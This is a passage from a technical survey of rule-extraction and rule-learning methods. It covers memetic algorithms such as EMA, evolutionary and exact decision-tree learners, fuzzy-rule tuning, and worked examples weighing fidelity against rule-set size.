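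Another approach is to make the rule differentiable. The condition x1 > a becomes sigmoid(k(x1 − a)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 around a, and AND becomes multiplication of the conditions' values. A gradient method can then adjust all thresholds at once, as it does with the weights of a neural network. This is especially useful when there are thousands of thresholds. Only the rule model needs to be differentiable, so the classifier can be of any kind.

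The steepness k is hard to choose. For a threshold of 0.5 and an input with x1 = 0.7, the derivative is about 1.05 in size when k is 10 but only about 0.0000002 when k is 100, so a steep condition is almost as flat as the original. A gentle condition behaves differently from the rule that people will read. With both thresholds at 0.5 and k = 10, the input (0.52, 0.52) gives each condition a value of 0.55. Their product is 0.30, so the smooth model predicts class 0, while the actual rule and the classifier both predict class 1. Training can start with a small k and increase it, but the finished rules may still lose fidelity when the smooth conditions become sharp. The choice of features must also be made continuous, for instance by giving each condition a weight, and rounding these weights can reduce fidelity further. Local search avoids these losses because it scores the sharp rules throughout,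 but it changes only one or a few things at a time.

### Greedy and exact tree learners

The most common alternative is a greedy decision tree learner such as C4.5. It chooses the split that looks best at that point, divides the data, and repeats this in each branch without reconsidering earlier splits. This makes it fast, and it works well on many data sets.

Choosing splits one at a time fails when two splits are useful only in combination. Krȩtowski tested C4.5 on a two-by-two chessboard, with the colour of each field as its class. Any single vertical or horizontal cut leaves both colours equally common on each side, so no first split improves the classification. C4.5 made no split and assigned everything to one class, which is right half of the time. Krȩtowski's memetic algorithm, which evolves whole trees, found the correct tree, with 99.9% accuracy. C4.5 also succeeded on a three-by-three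 board, because a cut after the first column leaves more of one colour than the other in that column.

Real data seldom follow a two-row chessboard pattern, and on 15 real data sets the memetic algorithm was more accurate than C4.5 on seven and less accurate on eight. Its trees were smaller on 13, sometimes much smaller. On a data set of satellite images, C4.5's tree was 23 times as large and only 1.7 percentage points more accurate. For someone who wants readable rules, this difference in size is a stronger argument for evolution than the accuracy results. The drawback is running time, since Krȩtowski's algorithm took seven hours for 500,000 examples on an ordinary computer of the period.

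Exact methods can prove that no better tree of the permitted size exists, which greedy and evolutionary methods cannot do. OCT, for example, translates tree learning into equations with yes-or-no variables and passes them to a general solver. In *A Novel Memetic Strategy for Optimized Learning of Classification Trees*, Aldinucci (2023) compared OCT with the memetic algorithm Tree Memetic Optimization (TMO) and with CART, another standard greedy learner. The comparison used 14 data sets, trees with two, three or four levels of splits, and a limit of 600 seconds per run.

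TMO starts with 100 trees from a random forest and improves each with a local search called TAO, which adjusts the splits of one level at a time while the other levels stay fixed. In each of five generations, TMO pairs every tree with a random partner. Their child takes each split from the partner with 75% probability and otherwise from the first tree. TAO then improves the child on a random resample of the training data, and the child replaces the first tree if it is more accurate on the full training set. Aldinucci also ran TAO once on the CART tree, without evolution. The table gives the test accuracy of four-level trees on two small and two large data sets.

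| Data set | Examples | CART | TAO | TMO | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 194 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 72.3% | 77.4% |
| Heart images (SPECTF) | 267 | 72.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 78.5% |
| Spam | 4,601 | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| Phishing | 11,055 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% | Out of memory |

OCT did best on these two small data sets. Aldinucci attributes such successes to a penalty on the number of splits, which favours simpler trees that generalise better. Proofs of optimality explain little of this success, because the solver almost never completed one in the time allowed. On the phishing data, the solver exceeded 128 gigabytes of memory. These failures are evidence against only one exact formulation under one time limit. Matt and colleagues mention others, based on constraint programming and dynamic programming, that Aldinucci did not test.

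TMO had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on nine data sets with two levels, ten with three and six with four. Comparing it with TAO shows what evolution adds to local search. Averaged over the 14 data sets, TMO was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than TAO with two levels, 0.1 points less accurate with three, and 0.6 points more accurate with four. These differences are small, even though TMO ran the local search about 600 times and TAO ran it only once. Running TAO from 600 different trees and keeping the best result would have been a fairer test of evolution.

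### Whether local search repays its cost

TMO always includes local search, so Aldinucci's results cannot show what local search adds to evolution. Measuring that requires running the same evolutionary algorithm with and without local search, using the same amount of computation. Plain evolution with 100 rule sets and 50 generations scores 5,000 candidates. If local search tries 20 changes to each of them, the memetic version scores 105,000, so plain evolution should be allowed to run for 1,050 generations. Running time can be a better measure of computation than the number of scores, because moving one threshold only affects the inputs between its old and new values, and an efficient program rechecks only those.

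Nel's algorithm evolves decision trees that start small and gain conditions over the generations. He calls his task rule extraction, but the algorithm learns from labelled data rather than from a trained classifier. He tested it without local search, with local search applied only to the final tree, and with local search throughout the run, 30 times each on six data sets. The three versions used the same settings but not the same amount of computation. On radar data about the ionosphere, applying local search to the final tree raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and using it throughout the run added about 7 more. The version with local search throughout gave better or equal results on most of the data sets. On diabetes data, the final average of its best trees was 0.5 points below that of the version without local search.

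The memetic version also produced more rules. Its best tree for the ionosphere data had eight, compared with three for plain evolution. Nel reports that the memetic version needed substantially more computation, and because all versions had the same limit on generations, plain evolution had far fewer chances to try thresholds. Plain evolution was also a weak baseline. It barely improved during most runs, which Nel attributes to a faulty mechanism for adding conditions, and in earlier tests it was less accurate on average than C4.5. Nel did not compare the memetic version with C4.5 directly.

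Krȩtowski found a smaller benefit over a stronger baseline. His memetic algorithm was more accurate than its purely evolutionary version on 12 of 15 real data sets, by an average of 0.9 percentage points over all 15. Unlike in Nel's result, local search also made the trees smaller on 12 of the 15, so it does not necessarily lead to more rules. Krȩtowski's fitness function subtracts a small penalty for every node, which may explain the difference. By default, his algorithm locally optimises only about 5% of the new tests made by mutation, which should keep the extra computation modest, but he reports no running times or evaluation counts for the two versions.

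Czajkowski and Kretowski ran the most informative test in *Does Memetic Approach Improve Global Induction of Regression and Model Trees?*, using trees that predict quantities instead of classes. They varied the share of mutations that use local search and measured both the time and the result. On an artificial data set, all three settings below found the same tree with the same error. The times are relative to plain evolution.

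| Mutations with local search | Iterations needed | Time per iteration | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 6,400 | 2.8 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 4,650 | 6.9 | 1.14 |

A little local search cut the running time by more than a third. With a lot of it, the search needed the fewest iterations but took longer than plain evolution. Recalculating the predictions in the leaves after every mutation saved much more time. With this change, plain evolution needed only 970 iterations and less than 4% of its original time. Czajkowski and Kretowski regard this recalculation as a kind of local optimisation too. In a classification rule set, the equivalent would be to reset each rule's class to the most common label among the inputs it covers, which requires hardly any searching.

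On two real data sets, regression trees had the lowest error after 5,000 iterations with the 50% local search setting, but on one of them this setting took 14 times as long as plain evolution. Czajkowski and Kretowski report that plain evolution reached similar results when it ran for as long. Comparisons that stop after a fixed number of generations, as Nel's do, therefore probably overstate the value of local search. Czajkowski and Kretowski recommend the 10% setting when time is limited.

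### From labelled data to a trained classifier

The size of the search space and the steps in the score are the same in rule extraction as in learning rules from labelled data, because they depend on the form of the rules. The accuracy figures carry over less directly. In labelled data, two patients with identical features can have different diagnoses, so a search that fits the training labels more closely may only be fitting noise. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer for the same input, and the user can query it as often as the budget allows, so a closer fit is more likely to hold on new inputs.

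For this reason, the larger data sets in Aldinucci's study are probably the better guide to extraction. On the four with more than 3,000 examples, TMO was ahead of TAO in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 1.3 percentage points. The large differences, some favoring TMO and others TAO, occurred on the small data sets, where a few test examples can change the result.

Threshold tuning may also matter more when rules are extracted from a neural network than when they are learned from typical labelled data. When single-feature rules approximate a network's slanted border with a staircase, the thresholds at every step affect fidelity. This is a reason to expect local search to help, but none of these experiments measured fidelity to a trained classifier. Researchers could test this directly by taking the evolutionary rule search that Kodavanti and colleagues use to explain a trained network,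 running it for the same length of time with and without threshold tuning, and comparing the fidelity of the two rule sets on fresh inputs.

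## A memetic rule-search algorithm step by step

The Evolutionary Memetic Algorithm (EMA), which Ang and colleagues published in 2010, is a convenient example because it clearly divides the work between evolution and local search. Evolution determines which rules a decision list contains and their order, and local search adjusts the contents of each rule. The settings and results below come from Ang's thesis, which describes the whole algorithm.

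EMA learns from labelled data, so its results are evidence about rule induction. If a classifier's predictions replaced the true classes, the accuracy in EMA's score would measure fidelity to the classifier, and the same algorithm would extract rules from it. The worked example in this section makes this change, but Ang's experiments do not.

### How EMA stores a rule set

In an evolutionary algorithm for rules, each candidate is either a single rule (the Michigan encoding) or a whole rule set (the Pittsburgh encoding). The encodings are named after the universities where they originated. Under the Michigan encoding, each rule gets its own score and the whole population serves as the classifier. Ang notes that the Michigan encoding makes the search space much smaller and usually leads to faster convergence.

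Scoring each rule separately misses how the rules interact. EMA uses the Pittsburgh encoding, so each candidate is a complete decision list and its score reflects these interactions.

EMA stores each rule as a block with four parts, which Ang calls strings. For the running example with two features, the rule IF 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 1 could look like this:

| String | Entry for x1 | Entry for x2 |
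|---|---|---|
| Boundary (lower and upper) | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.9 |
| Masking | 1 | 0 |
| Operator | between the boundaries | at least the lower boundary |
| Class | class 1, for the whole rule | |

The masking string switches features on and off. Here x2 is off, so the rule has no condition on it, but the block still holds boundaries and an operator for x2. If a mutation changes x2's 0 in the masking string to 1, the rule gains the condition x2 ≥ 0.4. This lets the algorithm drop a feature and bring it back later without finding its threshold again.

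There are four operators: x ≥ L, x ≤ U, L ≤ x ≤ U, and "x ≤ L or x ≥ U", where L and U are the lower and upper boundaries. The last one lets a single condition exclude an interval from within a feature's range. This is useful in the search but makes the rule harder to read, because the reader has to keep two separate intervals in mind. Counting conditions doesn't capture this difficulty, since "x ≤ 0.2 or x ≥ 0.9" counts as one condition, just like "x ≤ 0.2".

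With n features, a block holds 2n boundaries, n masking bits, n operators and one class, or 4n + 1 values in total. That makes 17 values for Ang's iris data, which have four features, and 37 for his breast cancer data, which have nine. A candidate is a sequence of any number of such blocks, so EMA can insert or delete a rule without changing the others. EMA uses the most common class in the training data as the default.

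### The fitness function

EMA scores a rule set with a weighted sum, in which every term is a percentage:

fitness = accuracy + 0.2 × support + 0.2 × confidence.

Ang calls coverage "support". Confidence is the share of covered inputs that the rules classify correctly. Ang borrowed both ideas from association rule mining, which looks for patterns such as "customers who buy flour and eggs also buy sugar". The user can change the weights, but Ang kept accuracy at 1 and support and confidence at 0.2 each, so the highest possible fitness is 140.

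When the rules cover every input, confidence equals accuracy and the formula reduces to 20 + 1.2 × accuracy. The two additional terms therefore affect the ranking only when at least one rule set leaves some inputs to the default class.

The formula has no term for size, and the support term can even favor longer lists. For example, a list with the single rule IF x1 ≥ 0.8 THEN class 1 and default class 0 has 66% fidelity, 20% coverage and 90% confidence over the unit square, so its fitness is 66 + 4 + 18 = 88. Adding IF x1 ≥ 0 THEN class 0 at the bottom changes no predictions, because it gives the remaining points the class they already had by default, but it raises coverage to 100% and fitness to 99.2. A user who wants short explanations has to add a penalty for size or make size a second objective.

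### Selection, crossover and mutation

Each generation starts with a population of parents, 30 in most of Ang's experiments. To choose a parent for crossover, EMA draws two at random, selects the fitter one and returns both to the population. This procedure, called a binary tournament, favors good rule sets only mildly. The best of the 30 wins about one tournament in 15, every one it enters, but a mediocre rule set also wins whenever it is paired with a worse one.

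Crossover happens with a probability of 0.7 and moves only whole rules. EMA pools both parents' rules and draws them at random. The first rule drawn goes to one child, the second goes to the other, and each remaining rule goes to a randomly chosen child. The children can therefore differ in length from both parents, and their rules are in a new order. Ang shuffles the rules to give good rules near the bottom of a list a chance to move up.

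Mutation adds or deletes whole rules at random positions. The number of rules is drawn from a normal distribution and is usually one, occasionally two or three. The probability that a child mutates starts at 0.7 and remains high for the first fifth of the generations. It then drops abruptly to about 0.18 and declines to 0.05 by the end. In a run of 50 generations, the search makes large jumps between different list structures in the first ten and mostly refines the results in the remaining 40.

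EMA then scores the children and stores the fittest, typically 30 out of 120, in an archive as large as the parent population. It tunes each archived rule set with local search, and the tuned versions become the parents of the next generation.

### One rule set through a generation

Suppose EMA is searching for rules that match the classifier in the running example, with fidelity measured over the whole unit square. One tournament selects the decision list from the first section:

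1. IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 0
2. IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1
3. Otherwise class 0

The other tournament selects a list of two rules, IF x1 ≥ 0.8 THEN class 1 and IF x2 ≤ 0.2 THEN class 0. Crossover pools the four rules. One child gets both rules of the decision list, in their original order, followed by IF x1 ≥ 0.8 THEN class 1. The other child gets the remaining rule and has no further role in this example. The shuffle produces the first child's rule order by chance. If it had placed the rule on x2 > 0.5 above the one on x1 ≤ 0.3, the first child's fidelity would be 81% instead of 87%.

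Mutation then adds the rule from the encoding table, IF 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 1, at the bottom of the list. This rule is too broad. It corrects some of the default's errors just below x2 = 0.5, but it also assigns class 1 to many class 0 points at lower values of x2, and fidelity falls back to 81%. Suppose the child still ranks high enough to enter the archive. Local search then improves the rule by switching on the dormant condition x2 ≥ 0.4, which limits the rule to a strip where most points belong to class 1, and by moving the upper boundary for x1 from 0.7 to 0.78.

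| Stage | Fidelity | Coverage | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list selected as a parent | 81.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 112.0 |
| Child after crossover | 87.0% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 119.7 |
| After mutation adds a rule | 81.0% | 85.0% | 80.6% | 114.1 |
| After local search switches on x2 ≥ 0.4 | 88.0% | 77.0% | 88.3% | 121.1 |
| After local search moves the boundary to 0.78 | 88.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 122.0 |

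The new rule made the child worse at first and helped only after tuning. Without local search, the child would have competed with a fitness of 114.1 and might have lost to the same child without the rule. The changes in this example were chosen for clarity, and an actual run would try many useless changes for each one that helps.

### The two local searches

Ang tested two versions of local search. Both keep the number and order of the rules fixed and change only the contents of the blocks. Each version runs for ten rounds, creating five variants of the rule set in each round and carrying the best into the next.

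The first version is a micro-genetic algorithm, a genetic algorithm with a very small population. It starts from a single rule set, so crossover has no second parent and works on two rules from that set instead. It picks a cut between two features and swaps everything the rules store for the features after the cut, but each rule keeps its class. For example, the two rules might be IF x1 ≥ 0.8 AND x2 ≥ 0.1 THEN class 1 and IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 0. A cut between x1 and x2 turns them into IF x1 ≥ 0.8 AND x2 ≤ 0.7 THEN class 1 and IF x1 ≤ 0.3 AND x2 ≥ 0.1 THEN class 0. Crossover happens with probability 0.9, and mutation follows.

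The second version uses only copying and mutation. Ang modelled it on clonal selection, in which the immune system multiplies the cells that best match an intruder, varies the copies and keeps the most effective ones. In EMA, the cell is a rule set, and a closer match means a lower classification error. Ang remarks that the two versions differ little apart from the crossover.

Mutation works in the same way in both. Each value in each block changes with probability

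0.2 / g + 0.05,

where g is the number of the round. The probability is 0.25 in the first round and 0.07 in the tenth. A mutated boundary moves by a random amount of up to 0.1 on a scale where every feature runs from 0 to 1. A mutated masking bit flips, a mutated operator becomes one of the other three, and a mutated class is replaced with a random one.

These are large changes for a local search. A list of 12 rules for the cancer data holds 12 × 37 = 444 values, so the first round changes about 111 of them in each variant and the last round about 31. Many of these changes have no effect because they apply to features that are switched off, but the method is much coarser than the threshold search in the previous section, which made one change at a time and kept it only if it helped. When EMA changes a hundred values together, the bad changes can easily hide the benefit of a good one.

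In Ang's description, the best of the five variants becomes the starting point of the next round, with no explicit comparison to the rule set they came from. If all five are worse than that rule set, the search would continue from a worse one. However, he writes that "fitter individuals" leave the local search, and his training curves rise smoothly, so the program may well keep the original when no variant beats it. Anyone who reimplements EMA should include the comparison, because it needs no extra scoring and guarantees that local search never returns a worse rule set than it received.

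### The cost of a run

Scoring rule sets takes up most of the computation, so the number of scored rule sets is a reasonable measure of cost. With G generations, P parents, O children, A archived rule sets, and a local search of t rounds with v variants each, this number is

E = G × (P + O + A × v × t).

The formula follows Ang in counting the parents in every generation, although a program could reuse their scores.

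| | Cancer and iris | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Generations (G) | 50 | 100 |
| Parents (P) and archive (A) | 30 each | 25 each |
| Children (O) | 120 | 150 |
| Variants (v) and rounds (t) of local search | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| Rule sets scored without local search | 7,500 | 17,500 |
| Rule sets scored with local search | 82,500 | 142,500 |

Local search accounts for 91% of the evaluations on the cancer and iris data and 88% on the diabetes data. Ang gives 150 evaluations per generation for cancer and iris and 175 for diabetes, but these figures include only the parents and children. With local search, the totals are 1,650 for cancer and iris and 1,425 for diabetes.

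Scoring 82,500 rule sets on 525 training patients means classifying about 43 million cases, which takes a modern computer seconds or minutes. On a million queried inputs, the same run would classify 82.5 billion cases. To reduce this work, the user could score most variants on a random sample and use the full set of inputs only for the archive.

### What Ang's experiments found

Ang tested EMA on three public data sets. The cancer data describe 699 breast tumors, of which 65.5% are benign. The diabetes data come from Pima patients, 65.1% of whom do not have the disease. The iris data cover three species of flower. He used 75% of each data set for training and 25% for testing, and ran each version of the algorithm 20 times.

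He compared the two versions of EMA with the same algorithm without local search and with the rule learner PART. Frank and Witten (1998) introduced PART in *Generating accurate rule sets without global optimization*. It builds a partial decision tree, extracts one rule from it, and repeats this for the next rule. Unlike EMA, it never optimises the rule set as a whole. The table shows the average accuracy.

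| | Cancer | Diabetes | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, EMA with either local search | 97.6% | 82% | 98.9% |
| Training data, without local search | 95.7% | 77.8% | 94.2% |
| Test data, EMA with micro-genetic search | 97.4% | 75.1% | 97.3% |
| Test data, EMA with immune-inspired search | 97.6% | 75.2% | 97.0% |
| Test data, without local search | 96.2% | 73.2% | 94.6% |
| Test data, PART | 94.9% | 74.0% | 93.7% |

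Both versions of EMA beat the version without local search on all three data sets. The gains on the test data are 2.6 to 3.5 times their standard errors, calculated from the spread over the 20 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in the search. But the gains are small. On the iris test set, the rules found with local search classified about one more of the 37 flowers correctly. The two kinds of local search never differ by more than one standard error, so the crossover inside the micro-genetic algorithm made no detectable difference.

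Local search improved the worst runs more than the average. The least accurate iris run reached 94.6% with either local search method and 83.8% without local search. On the diabetes data, the worst runs reached 71.9% and 72.4% with the two methods and 68.8% without them. This matters to someone who can run the algorithm only once.

The comparison favors EMA because both versions ran for the same number of generations, so the one with local search evaluated 11 times as many rule sets on the cancer and iris data. However, Ang reports that fitness had levelled off in all versions after 50 generations on the cancer data, which suggests that more generations of the same kind would have added little there.

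The second, more serious problem is that EMA's main loop has no operator that changes a threshold. Crossover moves whole rules, and mutation adds or deletes them. When Ang switched off the local search, the algorithm could no longer adjust existing rules and could get better thresholds only from random new ones. Ordinary threshold mutation in the main loop might have closed much of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that tuning the rules helps, but not that tuning requires a separate local search.

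The comparison with PART is also loose. Ang gives minimum and maximum accuracies for every method except PART, which suggests that he took PART's figures from earlier work instead of running it on the same training and test data.

On the diabetes data, local search raised accuracy by about four percentage points in training but by only two in testing. The rest of the gain came from fitting peculiarities of the training patients. Users of EMA for extraction can check for this effect by comparing fidelity on the training inputs with fidelity on newly queried ones.

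The rule sets were rather long for explanations, with a median of about 12 or 13 rules for cancer, 21 or 22 for diabetes, and seven or eight for iris. Working through 21 rules in order takes a reader some effort, and the diabetes model is only ten percentage points more accurate than always predicting "no diabetes". Without local search the lists were even longer, probably because an algorithm that cannot correct a badly placed threshold has to add another rule to compensate. Ang counts the shorter lists as a further benefit of local search.

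### A rule set that EMA produced

Ang prints one of the rule sets for the iris data. With thresholds rounded to two decimals and all lengths in centimetres, it reads:

1. IF petal length ≤ 2.96 THEN setosa
2. IF (sepal length ≤ 5.76 or ≥ 5.95) AND petal length ≥ 4.15 AND (petal width ≤ 1.06 or ≥ 1.70) THEN virginica
3. IF petal length ≥ 4.97 THEN virginica
4. IF 4.77 ≤ sepal length ≤ 6.69 AND petal width ≥ 1.95 THEN setosa
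5. IF 2.87 ≤ petal length ≤ 5.28 THEN versicolor
6. Otherwise versicolor

Ang points out that the list never uses sepal width and infers that the task may not require it. The list makes only two errors on all 150 flowers. But the search's score ignores size, so it does not favor smaller lists.

Rule 4 assigns flowers with very wide petals to setosa, the species with the narrowest petals. It causes no errors on these data because rules 2 and 3 have already classified every flower with petals that wide. Since the rule never applies, removing it would not improve the score. A reader cannot tell from the list that the rule is never used, and might conclude that wide petals indicate setosa.

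Rule 5 does apply to many flowers, but it gives them the same class as the default. Deleting rules 4 and 5 would leave all 150 predictions unchanged and reduce the number of conditions from eight to five. But coverage would fall from 100% to 68% and fitness from 138.4 to 131.9, so EMA ranks the longer list higher.

In this example, a rule that repeats the default class accounts for about a third of the coverage, which affects how to read Ang's coverage figures. His rules covered between 99.6% and 100% of the test data in all versions, and he concludes that the accuracy comes from the evolved rules and that the choice of default class hardly matters.

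The condition on sepal length in rule 2 has a different origin. It affects only one flower, a versicolor with a sepal length of 5.9 cm and unusually wide petals, which the rule would otherwise assign to virginica. To classify that flower correctly, the search excluded a two-millimetre gap from the range of sepal lengths. A botanist would be unlikely to accept this gap as a reason for telling the species apart.

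A cleaning step after the search would remove the two superfluous rules. The program deletes each rule in turn and restores it only if a prediction changes. For a list of 20 rules, this takes 20 more evaluations, which is negligible next to the 82,500 in a full run. This test would keep the condition on sepal length, because it changes one prediction. A user who wants the shorter rule has to accept a small loss of fidelity.

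### Which candidates to refine, and for how long

EMA first selects which children enter the archive, then applies local search to every rule set in it. Refining all 120 children before selection would require scoring 6,000 variants per generation instead of 1,500.

The disadvantage is that children compete before their thresholds are tuned. In the worked example, the new rule lowered the child's fitness from 119.7 to 114.1. If the archive had required a fitness of at least 115, EMA would have discarded the child before local search could raise its fitness to 122.0 with two small changes. One compromise is to give every child one or two rounds of local search before the competition and the full ten rounds only to those that enter the archive. Another is to refine a random share of the candidates, as Krȩtowski does in his decision tree algorithm.

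Reducing the number of rounds from ten to five would cut the total for the cancer data from 82,500 scored rule sets to 45,000. The early generations seem the best place to use fewer rounds, because precise thresholds soon become obsolete while up to 70% of the children gain or lose rules in each generation. Starting with one or two rounds and adding more as mutation becomes rarer would shift the tuning to the lists that are likely to last. Ang did not vary the number of rounds, so his results do not show how many are worthwhile.

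### Writing improvements back

After local search improves a rule set, the algorithm can store the improved version in the population, as EMA does. This is called Lamarckian refinement, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The alternative, Baldwinian refinement, is named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. It keeps the original rule set but gives it the improved version's score. Tuning then affects which rule sets become parents, but their children inherit the untuned thresholds.

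In the running example, the rules IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1 and IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1 both have a fidelity of 0.75, so plain evolution favors neither. Tuning cannot improve the rule with one condition, but lowering both thresholds to about a third raises the fidelity of the rule with two conditions to 0.83. Under either kind of refinement, the rule with two conditions then wins a tournament between them. Its children start with the lower thresholds under Lamarckian refinement, but under Baldwinian refinement they start with 0.5 again, and the algorithm has to repeat the tuning in every generation.

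Lamarckian refinement is therefore usually faster, but it risks premature convergence, in which the population becomes uniform before the search has explored enough alternatives. Storing the tuned rule sets can make candidates identical, as in the nested genetic algorithm of Matt and colleagues, whereas Baldwinian refinement preserves their differences.

EMA's shuffling also causes a problem because local search tunes each rule's thresholds to the other rules in the list. The new rule in the worked example ended with an upper boundary of 0.78 for x1, which makes sense only because another rule handles x1 ≥ 0.8. If the next crossover sends the two rules to different children, the boundary is too low and local search has to move it again. Each crossover therefore loses part of what Lamarckian refinement stored.

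People read the rules as an explanation, so the finished rule set must contain the tuned thresholds. A Baldwinian algorithm therefore has to run one last local search on its best candidate and write the result back. Otherwise the user would see rules that are less faithful to the classifier than the reported score indicates.

### Local search by gradients

EMA's local searches are evolutionary. *A new memetic approach for the classification rules extraction problem* also uses a genetic method for its local search and describes the combination as "purely evolutionary". Other memetic algorithms replace the random changes with calculated ones. This requires rules whose output changes gradually with their parameters, as it does in fuzzy rules.

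In a fuzzy rule, a condition can hold to a degree. For example, the condition "x1 is high" might have the value 0 up to x1 = 0.3, then rise linearly to 1 at x1 = 0.7. An input with x1 = 0.6 then satisfies it to a degree of 0.75. The points where the line bends, called knots, take the place of a threshold. The rule set's output is a weighted combination of its rules, with more weight on those whose conditions hold to a higher degree.

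*Fuzzy rule extraction by bacterial memetic algorithms* combines such rules with an evolutionary algorithm modelled on bacteria. That algorithm copies a candidate several times, changes the same part in each copy, and passes the best version of that part on to the other copies. The local search is the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard technique for reducing squared errors. It computes the changes to all parameters together as

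δ = (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹ Jᵀr.

Here r lists the differences between the desired and current outputs, J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, I is the identity matrix, and μ limits the size of the step.

In an example with one parameter and one input, the first knot starts at 0.3 and the second always stays 0.4 above it. At x1 = 0.6 the condition has the value 0.75. If the desired value is 0.9, r is 0.15. Moving the first knot to the right lowers the value at a rate of 2.5, so J is −2.5. With μ = 0 the step is (−2.5 × 0.15) / 6.25 = −0.06, which moves the knot to 0.24 and gives the condition exactly the desired value. With μ = 6.25 the step is half as long. EMA would have to find such a change by trial and error. The gradient method also adjusts hundreds of knots in one step, but each step requires solving a system of equations that grows with the number of knots.

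A calculated step can also produce a meaningless rule. If two neighbouring knots lie at 0.48 and 0.52, and the method moves the first up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.02, they end up in the wrong order and no longer define a valid condition. *Fuzzy rule base extraction by the improved bacterial memetic algorithm* (2008) introduces new ways of handling this problem, known as knot order violation. They performed slightly better than the earlier method and were easier to build into the algorithm.

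Like EMA, the bacterial memetic algorithm performs rule induction. To use it on a classifier, the user would record the classifier's numerical output, such as the 0.95 that the running example gives at (0.9, 0.4), and fit the fuzzy rules to that. Relabelling with classes alone would lose much of the method's advantage, because a squared error works best with graded targets. This approach is possible only if the user can see the classifier's scores as well as its classes.

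*Using multiple populations of memetic algorithms for fuzzy rule-base optimization* (2010) comes closest to this use. Its method runs four kinds of evolutionary algorithm in separate populations, gives more computation to those making progress, and adds Levenberg–Marquardt steps to all of them. The stated aim is for fuzzy rule systems to emulate a desired behaviour better, such as that of a given mathematical function. A trained classifier's output is such a function, but the rules that emulate it would be harder to read than EMA's. For an input with x1 = 0.6, a reader would have to combine a rule whose condition holds to a degree of 0.75 with every other rule that partly applies.

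## Trading fidelity against comprehensibility

EMA's fitness function ignores the size of a rule set, so the rule list it produced for the iris data kept a rule that never applies. A search for explanations has to find rules that match the classifier and also keep the rule set short. These aims conflict because, once the thresholds are well tuned, increasing fidelity further usually takes more rules.

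### Measuring both aims

Let c(x) be the class that the classifier gives to input x, R(x) the class that the rule set gives, and n the number of inputs. Then

fidelity = (number of inputs with R(x) = c(x)) / n.

This measure is misleading when the classifier rarely predicts one of the classes. Suppose a fraud detector flags 20 of 1,000 payments. A rule set with no rules and the default class "legitimate" agrees with it on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98%, but it gives no reason for any of the 20 flags. Balanced fidelity avoids this by averaging over the two classes that the classifier predicts:

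balanced fidelity = ½ × (share of the classifier's class 0 inputs with R(x) = 0 + share of its class 1 inputs with R(x) = 1).

The empty rule set now scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Adding a rule that covers 15 of the flagged payments and 30 of the others lowers fidelity to 96.5% but raises balanced fidelity to 86.0%. A search that maximizes plain fidelity would discard this rule, even though it covers most of the flagged payments. Real data can be even more uneven. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) uses one data set in which only 0.17% of the card payments are fraudulent.

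Balanced fidelity is also biased. In the example, one flagged payment counts as much as 49 unflagged ones, so the search would accept up to 48 false alarms to catch one more flagged payment. Reporting both figures is safest.

No formula captures comprehensibility itself, so researchers count things that probably affect it. For m rules, where |r| is the number of conditions in rule r, the usual counts are

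number of rules = m,

condition count = |r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₘ|,

overlap = (number of inputs to which two or more rules apply) / n.

The decision list from the first section has two rules, three conditions and an overlap of 0.06, because both rules apply where x1 is at most 0.3 and x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The rules assign different classes there, so their order determines the prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) calls this negative overlap and finds that well-known rule learners produce models with this or related defects. Overlap between rules for the same class is less harmful because it makes the rule set redundant but not contradictory. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other common counts, such as the number of different features and the length of the longest rule.

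El Mekkaoui and colleagues also include consistency, the degree to which the rules' predictions stay the same when the network is retrained. Measuring it requires training several networks, so it is hard to use as a score in a search.

### The gain from each additional rule

The running example is simple enough that the best possible trade-off can be calculated. Suppose every rule has the form IF x1 > a AND x2 > b THEN class 1, and the default is class 0. Each rule covers a rectangle that extends to the top right corner of the square. Together, k rules cover a region whose lower left edge is a staircase with k steps. The rule set and the classifier disagree in the areas between this staircase and the diagonal.

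A well-placed staircase crosses the diagonal 2k times and so forms 2k + 1 triangles with it. In k + 1 of them the rules miss inputs of class 1, and in the other k they wrongly assign class 1. Every triangle has a right angle and two equal short sides, so a triangle with short sides of length s has an area of s²/2. The triangles lie side by side across the whole width of the square, so their lengths s add up to 1. For a fixed sum, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the lengths are equal, which makes each of them 1/(2k + 1). The smallest possible error is therefore

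(2k + 1) × ½ × (1/(2k + 1))² = 1 / (2(2k + 1)),

and the highest possible fidelity is 1 − 1/(2(2k + 1)).

For k = 1, this gives a fidelity of 0.833, the same as the tuned thresholds of 1/3 achieved earlier. For k = 2, the best rules are `IF x1 > 0.2 AND x2 > 0.6 THEN class 1` and `IF x1 > 0.6 AND x2 > 0.2 THEN class 1`, which together reach a fidelity of 0.900. They overlap on 16% of the square, but both predict class 1.

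One way to choose the number of rules is to subtract a fixed penalty from fidelity for each rule. The last three columns show the resulting scores.

| Rules | Conditions | Fidelity | Cost 0.1 per rule | Cost 0.05 per rule | Cost 0.02 per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.783 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.929 | 0.629 | 0.779 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.544 | 0.744 | 0.864 |

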